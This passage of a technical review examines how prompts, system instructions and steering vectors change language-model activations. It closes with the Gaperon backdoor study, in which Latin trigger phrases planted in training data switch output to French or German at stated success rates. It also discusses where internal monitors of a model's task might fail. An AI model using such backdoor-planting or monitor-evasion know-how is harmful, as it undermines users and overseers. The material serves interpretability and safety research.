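Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations after the fact. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when steering an existing token must give the same attention output as adding a prompt token. In the head from earlier, one query weights the condition 3 to 1 over the existing token. If their raw weights are 3 and 1, the two tokens have a total weight of 4 and a weighted average value of (0.25, 0.75). If steering gives the existing token alone that weight and value, the head's output will match the output with the condition token added, whatever other tokens the head attends to.

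The steering vector must therefore both move the value by (−0.75, 0.75) and raise the key's score enough to quadruple the weight. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some direction in the residual stream changes the score for this query but has no effect on the value. They can then set the value first and use that direction to adjust the weight. This requirement is mild because a head usually compresses thousands of dimensions into a hundred or so when it computes a value, so most directions have no effect on the result.

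The vector is built for one query. For the query that weights the condition 1 to 9, adding the condition gives (0.9, 0.1). The steered token still gives (0.25, 0.75) when there are no other tokens in the context. The two outputs are 0.92 apart, and the largest possible distance is 1.41.

Zhu and Zhu also show which queries keep the match exact. The query may change freely as long as it doesn't move along either of two directions. One determines how much attention the condition gets relative to the existing token, and the other determines how much steering multiplies the token's weight. If queries have 128 dimensions, at least 126 remain free. This sounds generous, but the excluded directions are the ones that matter when some tokens attend to the condition more than others do. Outside the matching set, the error has a limit:

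error ≤ D × (2‖Δk‖ + ‖s‖) / (4√d) × ρ

Here ρ is the query's distance from the matching set, D is the largest distance between any two values in the context, Δk is the condition's key minus the existing token's key, s is the change that steering makes to the key, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. The error also never exceeds D.

The theorem covers one head in one layer, with all other activations fixed. In a working model, a condition in an early layer changes the queries, keys and values in every later layer. Each layer also has many heads that read the same residual stream, and one vector may not reproduce the condition's effect on all of them. Zhu and Zhu state that they have not shown prompting and steering to be equivalent across a full model.

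The geometry was tested on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalisation and position encoding that the theorem leaves out. A steering vector fitted to match a four-token prompt had a very small error at the original query, and the error grew as the query moved away from the matching set. Longer prompts tended to give larger errors. Steering more tokens also tended to increase the error, so adding the same vector in more places does not make it match a prompt better.

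The vectors people use in practice are also only loosely related to these constructed ones. Zhu and Zhu describe the two as highly correlated in their main text, but in their appendix they report positive cosine similarities and call this partial alignment, which seems the safer description.

### Steering that stops after one token

A prompt influences a response from the start, and nobody has to intervene again at each new token. Zhu and Zhu asked whether steering could work the same way. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the first few generated tokens, then stops.

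The researchers tested steering on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it generally reduced accuracy less on general knowledge or maths questions. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. The researchers suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

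These comparisons are rough. Zhu and Zhu tuned the layer and strength of steering on 50 examples per task, but the prompts were fixed instructions of one or two sentences. For ordinary additive steering, they tried only four strengths, each ten times the last. Steering every token might have done less damage at a strength between two of these.

Steering one token strongly can partly substitute for steering many tokens weakly. The strength that approximately matches the attention output is the original strength multiplied by the total attention on all the steered tokens, divided by the attention on the chosen one. If the steered tokens together receive ten times as much attention as the chosen token, the chosen token should be steered ten times as strongly. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one this formula predicts gave the smallest average error.

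The formatting tasks are the most informative about how a condition's effect lasts. The model reasons through a problem before it writes the final answer, so steering at the start affected text written well after the steering had ended. The altered activation at the steered token remains available to attention heads at later tokens, and the words generated under its influence remain in the context. Either could carry the effect forward, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. A further experiment could restore the original activation, keep the generated words, and test whether the format persists.

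### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe context as a change to the model's weights. Let a be the attention output at some token without the condition, and let δ be what the condition adds to it. The first step of the MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The MLP would receive the same signal without the condition if W changed by:

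ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), which is what the condition would have produced. ΔW is a rank-1 update, so it responds to only one direction of input and changes the result along only one direction. It is the smallest update that gives this result. A real transformer also carries the attention output past the MLP in the residual stream, so an exact match also requires adding the vector δ.

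The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain much on its own. The model never computes the update, and calculating it requires first running the model with and without the condition to get δ. Dherin and colleagues note that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, even the random ones a model has before training. It therefore can't be used to tell what a model has learned to do with a particular condition. The researchers also show that the updates can be written as steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, but acknowledge that any sequence of added updates can take this form.

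The update also differs from token to token. In the worked head, a is (1, 0) at both positions, but the update has to turn it into (0.25, 0.75) at one and (0.9, 0.1) at the other, which no fixed matrix can do. Dherin and colleagues likewise conclude that, for transformers in general, a single weight change can't reproduce a context exactly.

A fixed update can still be a good approximation. In a one-layer transformer that performed linear regression, a fixed update was fitted to as many as 100 queries, and its error on new queries approached its error on the fitted ones as the number of fitted queries grew. This may not hold for a system instruction in a large language model, because tokens in ordinary text vary far more than inputs to a regression problem.

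Later work extends the exact result, but it still depends on the token. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to a block modelled on Google's Gemma, as long as one intermediate vector has no zero components. Innocenti and Achour extend it to every position, later blocks and layer normalisation in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), and test their version on simple regression tasks.

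### Context as evidence

A different approach ignores individual heads and asks how a prompt changes the model's overall choice between two behaviours. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the choice as a belief in a concept, such as a persona. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and a steering vector changes how likely it was to begin with:

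log odds of the concept = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here, b is the starting log odds, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples that fit the persona. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. When α is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each further example count for less.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log odds, and suppose steering adds 2.

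| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 38 points in two of the rows and by less than 2 points in the last. Similarly, the Reddit token mattered less once the text had revealed its source. Steering also reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4.

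Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about five personas and up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted it to data from some steering strengths, then used it to predict the model's behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. This is good evidence that the two effects add in log odds over the tested range. However, they fitted the equation to averages, and smooth S-shaped curves are fairly easy to fill in between known points.

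The evidence that both methods change the same internal belief is weaker. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, the pattern did not hold at large steering strengths, and the method had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. When Bigelow and colleagues scaled steering vectors to equal length, those computed from prompts with several examples had less effect than those computed from a single question. This is hard to explain if examples simply push activations further along the same direction, and the researchers have no explanation yet.

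The experiments also used examples rather than instructions or trained control codes, and the equation has no separate term for a condition token. If a condition supplied a fixed amount of evidence, it would add a constant to the log odds, as steering does, so behaviour alone could not show whether the condition had acted as evidence or changed the starting belief.

### When does a condition add a vector?

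We can always describe a condition token's effect on a later token as a vector, by taking two runs that differ in the condition token and subtracting one run's activation from the other's at the same token and layer. This description is useful only if a vector measured in one place predicts what the condition does in another.

For a simple trait such as sycophancy or politeness, a fixed vector often predicts the overall behaviour well enough when applied at moderate strength in a suitable layer. Work on function vectors suggests that a compact signal can also carry a task learned from examples. A fixed vector usually describes the effect on individual tokens poorly, because attention delivers different amounts of the condition to different positions. A single direction whose strength varies by token is better, but even that fails for some formatting instructions. Instructions that take arguments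 would need a different vector for each argument, or several vectors at once.

A vector can also reproduce a behaviour without matching how the condition works. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, single-layer steering could induce a trait while leaving that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. An auditor who extracts a vector from the last token of a few prompts should therefore measure the size and direction of the condition's effect at other tokens and on other kinds of prompt before using the vector to describe what the condition does.

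## Where inside the model is a condition held?

Attention carries a condition to later tokens, but the model could hold it in different places along the way. It could keep the condition at its own tokens until a particular layer reads it, spread it across later tokens and most layers, or reduce it to one direction at one position. The last would suit an auditor best, because a single value is easy to monitor. Some evidence supports each possibility, mostly from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and how much to trust it depends on what each method can detect.

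### Which layers change?

Usama and Chang made the broadest search, with their layer-by-layer comparison of system instructions. Their similarity score works as follows. For one question and one layer, let X be a table of activations from the run without the instruction, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Let Y be the same table from the run with the instruction. Subtracting each column's average from that column gives the centred tables X̄ and Ȳ, and their centred kernel alignment (CKA) is:

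CKA = ‖ȲᵀX̄‖² / (‖X̄ᵀX̄‖ × ‖ȲᵀȲ‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA compares how the tokens are arranged relative to one another in the two runs. The score is near 1 if tokens that are close together in one run are also close together in the other, and distant tokens stay distant. Usama and Chang averaged the scores over 100 general questions. They counted a layer as changed if its score was below 0.95, and called the share of changed layers "penetration depth". The table gives the averages for their 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

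| Type of instruction | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
| Domain | Be a physics professor | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Near-empty | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

The length of the instructions doesn't explain this order, since the safety instructions were slightly longer than the personas. Personas further from the model's usual style tended to change more layers. The Shakespearean actor changed 61.2% of layers, and the kindergarten teacher changed 36.2%. The order also held in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, personas changed 81.5% of layers and safety instructions changed 9.1%. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%.

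Models of similar size differed widely. Averaged over all 20 instructions, penetration was 17.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The steepest drop in CKA came in the first 6% of the network's depth in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, but in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2. An auditor who has found the layers that matter in one model therefore can't assume the same layers matter in another.

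Usama and Chang conclude that models reliably "see" safety instructions but do not deeply "act upon" them, and they offer this as an explanation of why users can prompt models to stop following such instructions. The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion, partly because of how CKA works.

### A change that CKA cannot detect

Suppose an instruction adds the same vector v to the activation of every token in a layer. The average activation x̄ then also moves by v, so centring removes the change:

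(xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄

Ȳ is therefore identical to X̄, and CKA is exactly 1. For example, three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4) have an average of (2, 2) and centred values of (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Adding (100, −50) to all three moves the average to (102, −48) but leaves the centred values unchanged, so CKA is still 1 even though the shift is many times larger than any difference between the tokens.

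This is a known property of CKA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes centring as a way to remove the influence of such offsets and notes that CKA also ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA ignores rotation and scaling, but they don't discuss offsets. Their bound on how far CKA can fall also assumes the activations are already centred.

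Uniform shifts matter because they can change behaviour. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction to the residual stream at one layer generally makes models refuse more of the requests they would otherwise accept. Adding the same amount of that direction to every token leaves CKA at that layer at 1. Usama and Chang suggest that a safety instruction may need to change only one direction, which is the kind of change their measure could most easily miss.

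A real condition rarely affects every token equally, and CKA can detect the uneven part of the change. Later layers may also respond to a uniform shift differently at different tokens, so CKA could detect some of its effect there. A score near 1 at one layer doesn't rule out a large uniform shift at that layer, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

Rotations can hide a change in the same way. *Representations in Motion* (2026) measures how far the direction for factual truth rotates at each layer when a system prompt tells a model to lie, using 156 wordings of the instruction.

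Usama and Chang checked CKA against two other measures. It correlated at 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other. But this method usually also centres the points first, so the agreement may reveal little about shifts. CKA's correlation with cosine similarity, which normally involves no centring, was only 0.03. Usama and Chang consider this unsurprising because cosine similarity doesn't capture how tokens relate to one another. They may be right, but cosine similarity was the only one of the two measures likely to register a uniform shift, and it gave almost no support to the CKA results.

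Short questions can also inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the standard formula tends towards 1 when there are far more features than samples, even for unrelated data. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows and d columns, the expected score is roughly d / (d + n). With 20 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.995, so two unrelated tables would count as unchanged. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, and personas did produce low scores. The bias therefore can't explain the order of the categories, but it does make a high score less informative.

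Usama and Chang compared halves of the data under identical instructions and got an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say their threshold of 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 is about 16. That is still far enough that the layers they count as changed almost certainly did change. But a layer that scores 0.97 counts as unchanged, even though it is nine standard deviations below the average. When they raised the threshold to 0.99, the lowest penetration of any model rose from 3.6% to 10.3%.

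### Do models act on safety instructions?

The choice of questions may explain much of the result. The 100 questions covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as harmful. A model can talk like a Shakespearean actor in answering any of them, but few if any would call for it to follow an instruction to refuse requests about hacking. A model that follows the safety instruction correctly should answer an ordinary question much as it would without it. A better test would measure the same layers on harmful requests.

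Behavioural evidence suggests that models do act on such instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, compared eight kinds of system prompt across 13 models. Under each prompt, ten open models received 850 requests, some harmful and some harmless but sensitive-looking. Three proprietary models each received only about 30. All 13 models were more likely to refuse under prompts that prioritised refusing than under prompts that prioritised answering. They included Qwen-2.5-72B, although Usama and Chang's safety instructions had changed only 5.1% of its layers.

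Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures to separate caution from judgement. H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the model is better at refusing unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whatever the request. The average c was 0.553 with prompts to answer and 0.302 with prompts to refuse. For a model with a d′ of 2.3, that drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 72% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The kind of prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′.

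A uniform shift would produce much the same pattern. If a model refuses when a request's activation lies far enough along some direction, shifting every request's activation equally in that direction makes refusals more common without separating safe requests from unsafe ones any better. But other mechanisms could produce the same refusal rates, so this is only a possible link between the two studies.

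Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) provide more direct evidence on shifts in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under different prompts, such as one asking about a story's topic and another about its emotion. They then looked for the simplest formula that turned the activations under one prompt into those under the other. The first formula only added a fixed vector. The second could also rotate all the activations and scale them uniformly, and later ones could stretch and mix dimensions.

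The first two formulas, which contain only the kinds of change that CKA ignores, explained much of the change. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced one layer's activation with the output of these formulas, the model's behaviour moved towards what the other prompt produced. However, only a formula that could mix dimensions came close to reproducing how the activations were arranged under the other prompt. It also brought the model's behaviour closer to what that prompt produced, so the changes that CKA can detect matter too. The comparison with Usama and Chang is also indirect, because Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared the last token across many texts, whereas Usama and Chang compared the tokens within each question. A shift shared across texts may not be shared by the tokens within a question.

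Usama and Chang's other experiments don't support their conclusion about safety either. Their probes identified the category of an instruction with 97.8% average accuracy, compared with 21% by chance. The probes' input was the difference between activations with and without the instruction. If each instruction added its own fixed vector, that difference would be the same for every question and very easy to classify, so one would expect a shift to produce both high probe accuracy and a high CKA score. Each of the 19 instructions also appeared 100 times in the data. Unless Usama and Chang held out whole instructions for testing, which they don't mention, the probes may have learned to recognise the 19 individual instructions rather than the five categories.

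The patching experiment counted only code-like lines, so it could show whether a layer affects an answer's format but not whether it affects refusals.

Usama and Chang also report a correlation of 0.761, across 17 models, between penetration and the size of the behavioural effect. Models with more changed layers tended to give more varied answers across the 20 instructions, but this doesn't show that, within a model, the instructions that change more layers have larger effects. SmolLM2-1.7B had an effect size of 0.493 with only 4.2% penetration, compared with 0.683 for OLMo-2-7B at 68.8%. The effect size was 1 minus the average word overlap between answers, so even SmolLM2's wording changed a great deal. Word overlap is also a poor measure of safety, because a refusal and an acceptance can differ by only a few words, while two refusals may share very little wording.

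The study establishes only that, on ordinary questions, safety instructions leave the arrangement of tokens almost unchanged in most layers, while personas and formats change it more.

### Following a persona from its own token

CKA needs the same tokens in both runs, so Usama and Chang could not apply it to the instruction, which is missing from the comparison run. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) avoided this problem by swapping one persona for another. Poonia and Jain told Llama 3.2 1B to act as some kind of student, such as a "good student" or a "bad student", and gave it multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge benchmark. Usually only one token differed between the two prompts, so they could match every position in one run with the same position in the other.

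On average, the probability of the correct answer was only 0.0045 lower for students described negatively than for those described positively. Poonia and Jain therefore limited patching to questions that the model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other. They copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one and measured how much this favoured the right answer.

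Patching had the largest effects in MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP layer, patching only the persona's own token worked nearly as well as patching every token, but this effect faded quickly in later MLP layers. Poonia and Jain also found that the early layers affected the output only indirectly, through other components. They propose that the early MLP layers turn the persona word into a richer description at its own position, which attention heads in the middle layers then read. Some of those heads paid less attention to racial or colour-based personas when they replaced the early MLP activations with those from other personas, which supports this account.

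Because the runs differ in only one token, every difference between them has to start there, which explains why patching the first layer at that token works well. The more informative result is that the middle attention layers matter most for the processing that follows. Poonia and Jain also argue that early MLP layers process meaning as well as syntax. Their experiment shows that these layers pass on differences between persona words that later affect the answer, but it doesn't show how much of each word's meaning the layers have computed by that point.

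Usama and Chang found much more widespread changes for personas. The two results are compatible, because a model playing a Shakespearean actor has to phrase every sentence differently, while one playing a "good student" only has to pick one of four answers. A condition's effect could start at one token, pass through a few attention layers, and then affect many later layers if the behaviour requires it. Poonia and Jain studied only one small model, so their layer numbers probably won't carry over to others.

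A condition's effect can also disappear by the final layer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models with instructions to "think about" a concept. All the models represented the concept above a baseline level. This representation remained in the final layer of Claude 3 models, but in Opus 4.1 it had returned to baseline by then, so it had effectively no influence on the output and could not have been found by examining that layer alone.

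### Can a condition become one number?

In Usama and Chang's study, restrictive and permissive safety instructions changed the same layers by nearly the same amounts. This may be because both set the same internal variable, but to opposite values. No one has shown this for those instructions, but researchers have found such a variable for a different choice, between using information in the prompt and facts learned in training.

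Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about France's capital. They instructed the model either to use only the context, making London the right answer, or to ignore it, making Paris the right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, then used patching at the last token to find where the instruction took effect.

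Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from a run with one instruction into a run with the other was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the context became likely only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model first settles which source to use, then retrieves the answer from it. They therefore looked for the decision at the end of layer 16 and trained a single direction, u, so that swapping the activation's component along u would switch the answer. With that direction, they could remove the instruction from the prompt and set its value by hand:

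new activation = old activation − (u · old activation) × u + k × u

The middle term removes the activation's existing value along u, and the last term replaces it with k. They used k = 6 for the context and k = −6 for the model's own knowledge.

A pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly under both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with the value set by hand and 95% with written instructions. The instruct model that had not been fine-tuned on the task scored 73% with the same direction, well above its score with written instructions. The base model scored 0% with the direction when given no examples, and a fine-tuned version of the base model also did poorly with it. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

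These results show that changing the activation along u can change the model's choice. There is also some evidence that written instructions work through u. Across versions of the model, accuracy on the task correlated at 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions placed the activation along u. But a direction trained to switch answers may do so through a route the model doesn't normally use, as earlier work on this kind of patching has shown. One could test for this by leaving the instruction in the prompt, removing only the activation's component along u, and checking whether the instruction stops working.

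Controlling a choice through one direction also doesn't mean that the model stores everything relevant to the choice there. Later studies have needed more room:

- *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses two dimensions to separate what comes from the context from what comes from memory. With a single direction, more of one always means less of the other.
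- *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) finds two groups of directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B that matter for moving remembered facts around. One holds facts about the words at the current position, and the other holds facts that don't depend on the current token.
- *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) scrambles 205 dimensions in Qwen3-8B, chosen because the model's output step reads them least. The model then follows the context much less often, while its recall of facts stays largely intact. Scrambling other dimensions that do equal damage to its general predictions harms both in layers 16 to 19.

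None of these studies directly retests Minder and colleagues' direction in the same model. The simplest reading that fits all four studies is that one direction can act as a switch between the two sources, while the information it selects takes up many more directions. If so, monitoring the switch could show which source the model is about to use, but not what it will output. The switch worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context than when it had to use the context as a step in further reasoning.

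### Instructions and examples of the same task

If a model turned every description of a task into the same internal signal, an auditor could monitor that signal however a user phrased the request. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using function vectors. A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs that can make a model perform a task even when the prompt doesn't specify the task.

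Take the task of naming a country's capital. The researchers first run prompts that specify the task and average each head's output at the last token. They then insert one head's average into a prompt that gives no useful information about the task, such as one whose examples have shuffled answers. The more this raises the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head scores. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the 20 highest-scoring heads:

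function vector = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₂₀

Davidson and colleagues built two sets of vectors for about 50 simple tasks, one from examples and one from written instructions. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding an instruction vector about a third of the way through the network raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 attention heads for each kind of prompt were mostly different. The two lists shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

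The overlap of four heads is small but larger than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads would share 0.4 heads on average. The cut-off at 20 probably makes the mechanisms look more separate than they are. Heads for instructions had lower scores than heads for examples, which suggests that more heads contribute to handling instructions. Small differences in score may therefore decide which ones reach the top 20.

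The researchers also selected heads using one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and combined them with activations from the other kind. Heads selected with instructions were more useful for carrying activations from examples than heads selected with examples were for carrying activations from instructions. They take this to mean that the model processes instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from examples. Some of the model's ability to process instructions seems to come from post-training. In OLMo-2-7B, vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, whereas vectors from examples already worked in the base model.

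Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which could mean that each contained something the other lacked. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues' method did not find a common representation, but they don't claim to have shown that none exists. They point out that without one, it could be hard to monitor tasks that users describe in unusual or deliberately obscure ways. A monitor built from written instructions might fail when a user gives the same task through examples, and testing it on reworded instructions would not reveal the problem.

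### Does a head carry the condition to another prompt?

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head because removing it harms a behaviour, a probe can decode the task from its activation, and restoring that activation undoes the harm. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether a head that passes these tests can also transfer the task to a different prompt. If a head's activation represents "add", copying that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

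In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke found five heads that were important for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. One of the five was in the first layer. Restoring its activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. On these tests, this head seems to signal which operation the model should perform.

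Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. As a control, he moved in an activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the corresponding score rose by 1.338. The patch was therefore changing the scores of many answers whatever the operation, so the first increase does not confirm the role.

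The full experiment covered about 8 of 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of question, and no head cleanly transferred the operation in any of them. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the transfer test covered selected attention heads but not MLP layers. In a related test on Qwen, Quirke found a direction in the residual stream that a probe could easily use to distinguish addition from subtraction in the first step of a two-step calculation. Steering along it produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%.

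Failures like these could also mean that the method can't transfer anything. Quirke checked this with a function vector, which raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer. In a small model trained only to add and subtract, steering could override an explicit instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a compact signal to steer.

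The function-vector result also limits what we can conclude from the earlier successes. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction before setting its value by hand, and Davidson and colleagues added their vectors to prompts with no instruction or with misleading examples. Neither result shows that the intervention would override a clear instruction to do the opposite. To find out whether an internal signal can suppress a condition, an auditor has to test it with that condition still in the prompt.

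## How does a planted trigger produce its behaviour?

A model can learn the link between a planted trigger and its behaviour only from training examples in which someone paired the two, because the trigger's wording doesn't describe the behaviour. An instruction such as "Refuse requests about hacking" does describe it, so the model can use what it already knows about hacking and refusals.

Researchers have traced such a link in unusual detail in Gaperon, a family of open models from the French research institute Inria.

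### Two Latin phrases

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English, French and code. The training data included 25,600 English texts that switch to French after a three-word Latin phrase, and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different one. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied these texts, and each appeared only once in training. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrases as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German.

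In one of the training examples, an English sentence lists the members a meeting is intended for. The trigger phrase interrupts the list, which then continues in French with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires". To the model, the phrase is much like a control code because it precedes a particular kind of text. It differs from CTRL's codes mainly because it is rare and no user could guess its meaning.

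Godey and colleagues tested the phrases on 1,000 documents from a newer web crawl. The French trigger switched the language in 91.2% of cases in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger worked nearly as well (89.6%, 98.3% and 99.0%), although German made up less than 1% of the training text. Planting a trigger doesn't always work. The training data of another open model family, Apertus, included 50 conversations with a trigger for German, each repeated twice. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to respond to it reliably, probably because there were so few examples.

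A known trigger with a harmless effect, such as a switch to French, makes a good test case. Researchers who know the phrase can compare runs that differ only in that phrase, and they can use the next-token scores to measure the change of language. Harmful output is much harder to measure. Kulumba and colleagues also point out that training a model to do harm when a trigger is present can make it behave worse without the trigger. However, switching to French is a simple behaviour and may not be typical of what an attacker would plant.

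### Does the trigger use the model's ordinary language heads?

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trigger works through its own components or through the attention heads that handle ordinary French and German. For each language, they invented ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one's token count word by word. Comparing the real trigger with the fake ones filters out the model's response to odd Latin phrases in general.

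The researchers took 1,000 English passages from after the models' training cut-off and split each into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. They had another language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. To find the heads that respond to the French trigger, they gave Gaperon an English opening followed by a fake trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average output over the runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became:

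effect of a head = log p(first French token, head patched) − log p(first French token, not patched)

They found the heads for ordinary French in the same way but without triggers. They took the averages from runs with a French opening and patched them into runs with an English one. Averaging over many passages removes most of what is specific to any single text.

For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads from the two experiments. They report the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on the two lists combined. For two lists of ten, this is:

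J = shared / (20 − shared)

The values ranged from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14), which means the trigger and the ordinary language shared between three and six of their top ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German.

Two random lists from that model's 1,024 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average. This baseline is slightly too low, because the trigger heads are mostly in the top third of the network, where heads are close to the output and can easily affect the next word. But even two random lists drawn entirely from the top third would share only about 0.3 heads on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap.

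The shared heads also seem to be ones the model uses for ordinary language. Mostly the same heads responded to Italian and Spanish openings, although nobody had planted triggers for those languages. The French and German triggers shared more heads in larger models: three in the smallest, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

A shared head may not do the same thing in both situations. Lasnier and colleagues took the layer-27 head that ranked highest on both lists in the 8-billion-parameter model and compared its average output after the French trigger with its average output after ordinary French. The cosine similarity was 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so the two outputs were related but far from identical. Across models and languages, the similarity ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Similarities between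 outputs for different languages were closer to 0.

### Removing the shared heads barely affects French

Lasnier and colleagues then removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. In all three models, removing the shared heads raised the perplexity of the German continuation by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than removing random heads did. For French, removing the shared heads made almost no difference in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models, whether the French came from the trigger or from a French opening.

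Patching shows that the shared heads can make French more likely, but the ablation gives no sign that the larger models need them to produce French, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they learned other ways to produce it, which compensate when these heads are ablated. This is plausible, since French made up 24 to 39% of the training text.

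The choice of measure may also contribute. The patching experiments measured only the first token of the continuation, while perplexity covers all of it. After a few French words, the text shows which language comes next, so the model may no longer depend on the trigger or the heads that respond to it. A model trained on little German might depend on those heads for longer. Repeating the ablation and measuring only the first token would help separate these explanations.

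### How nine tokens become one signal

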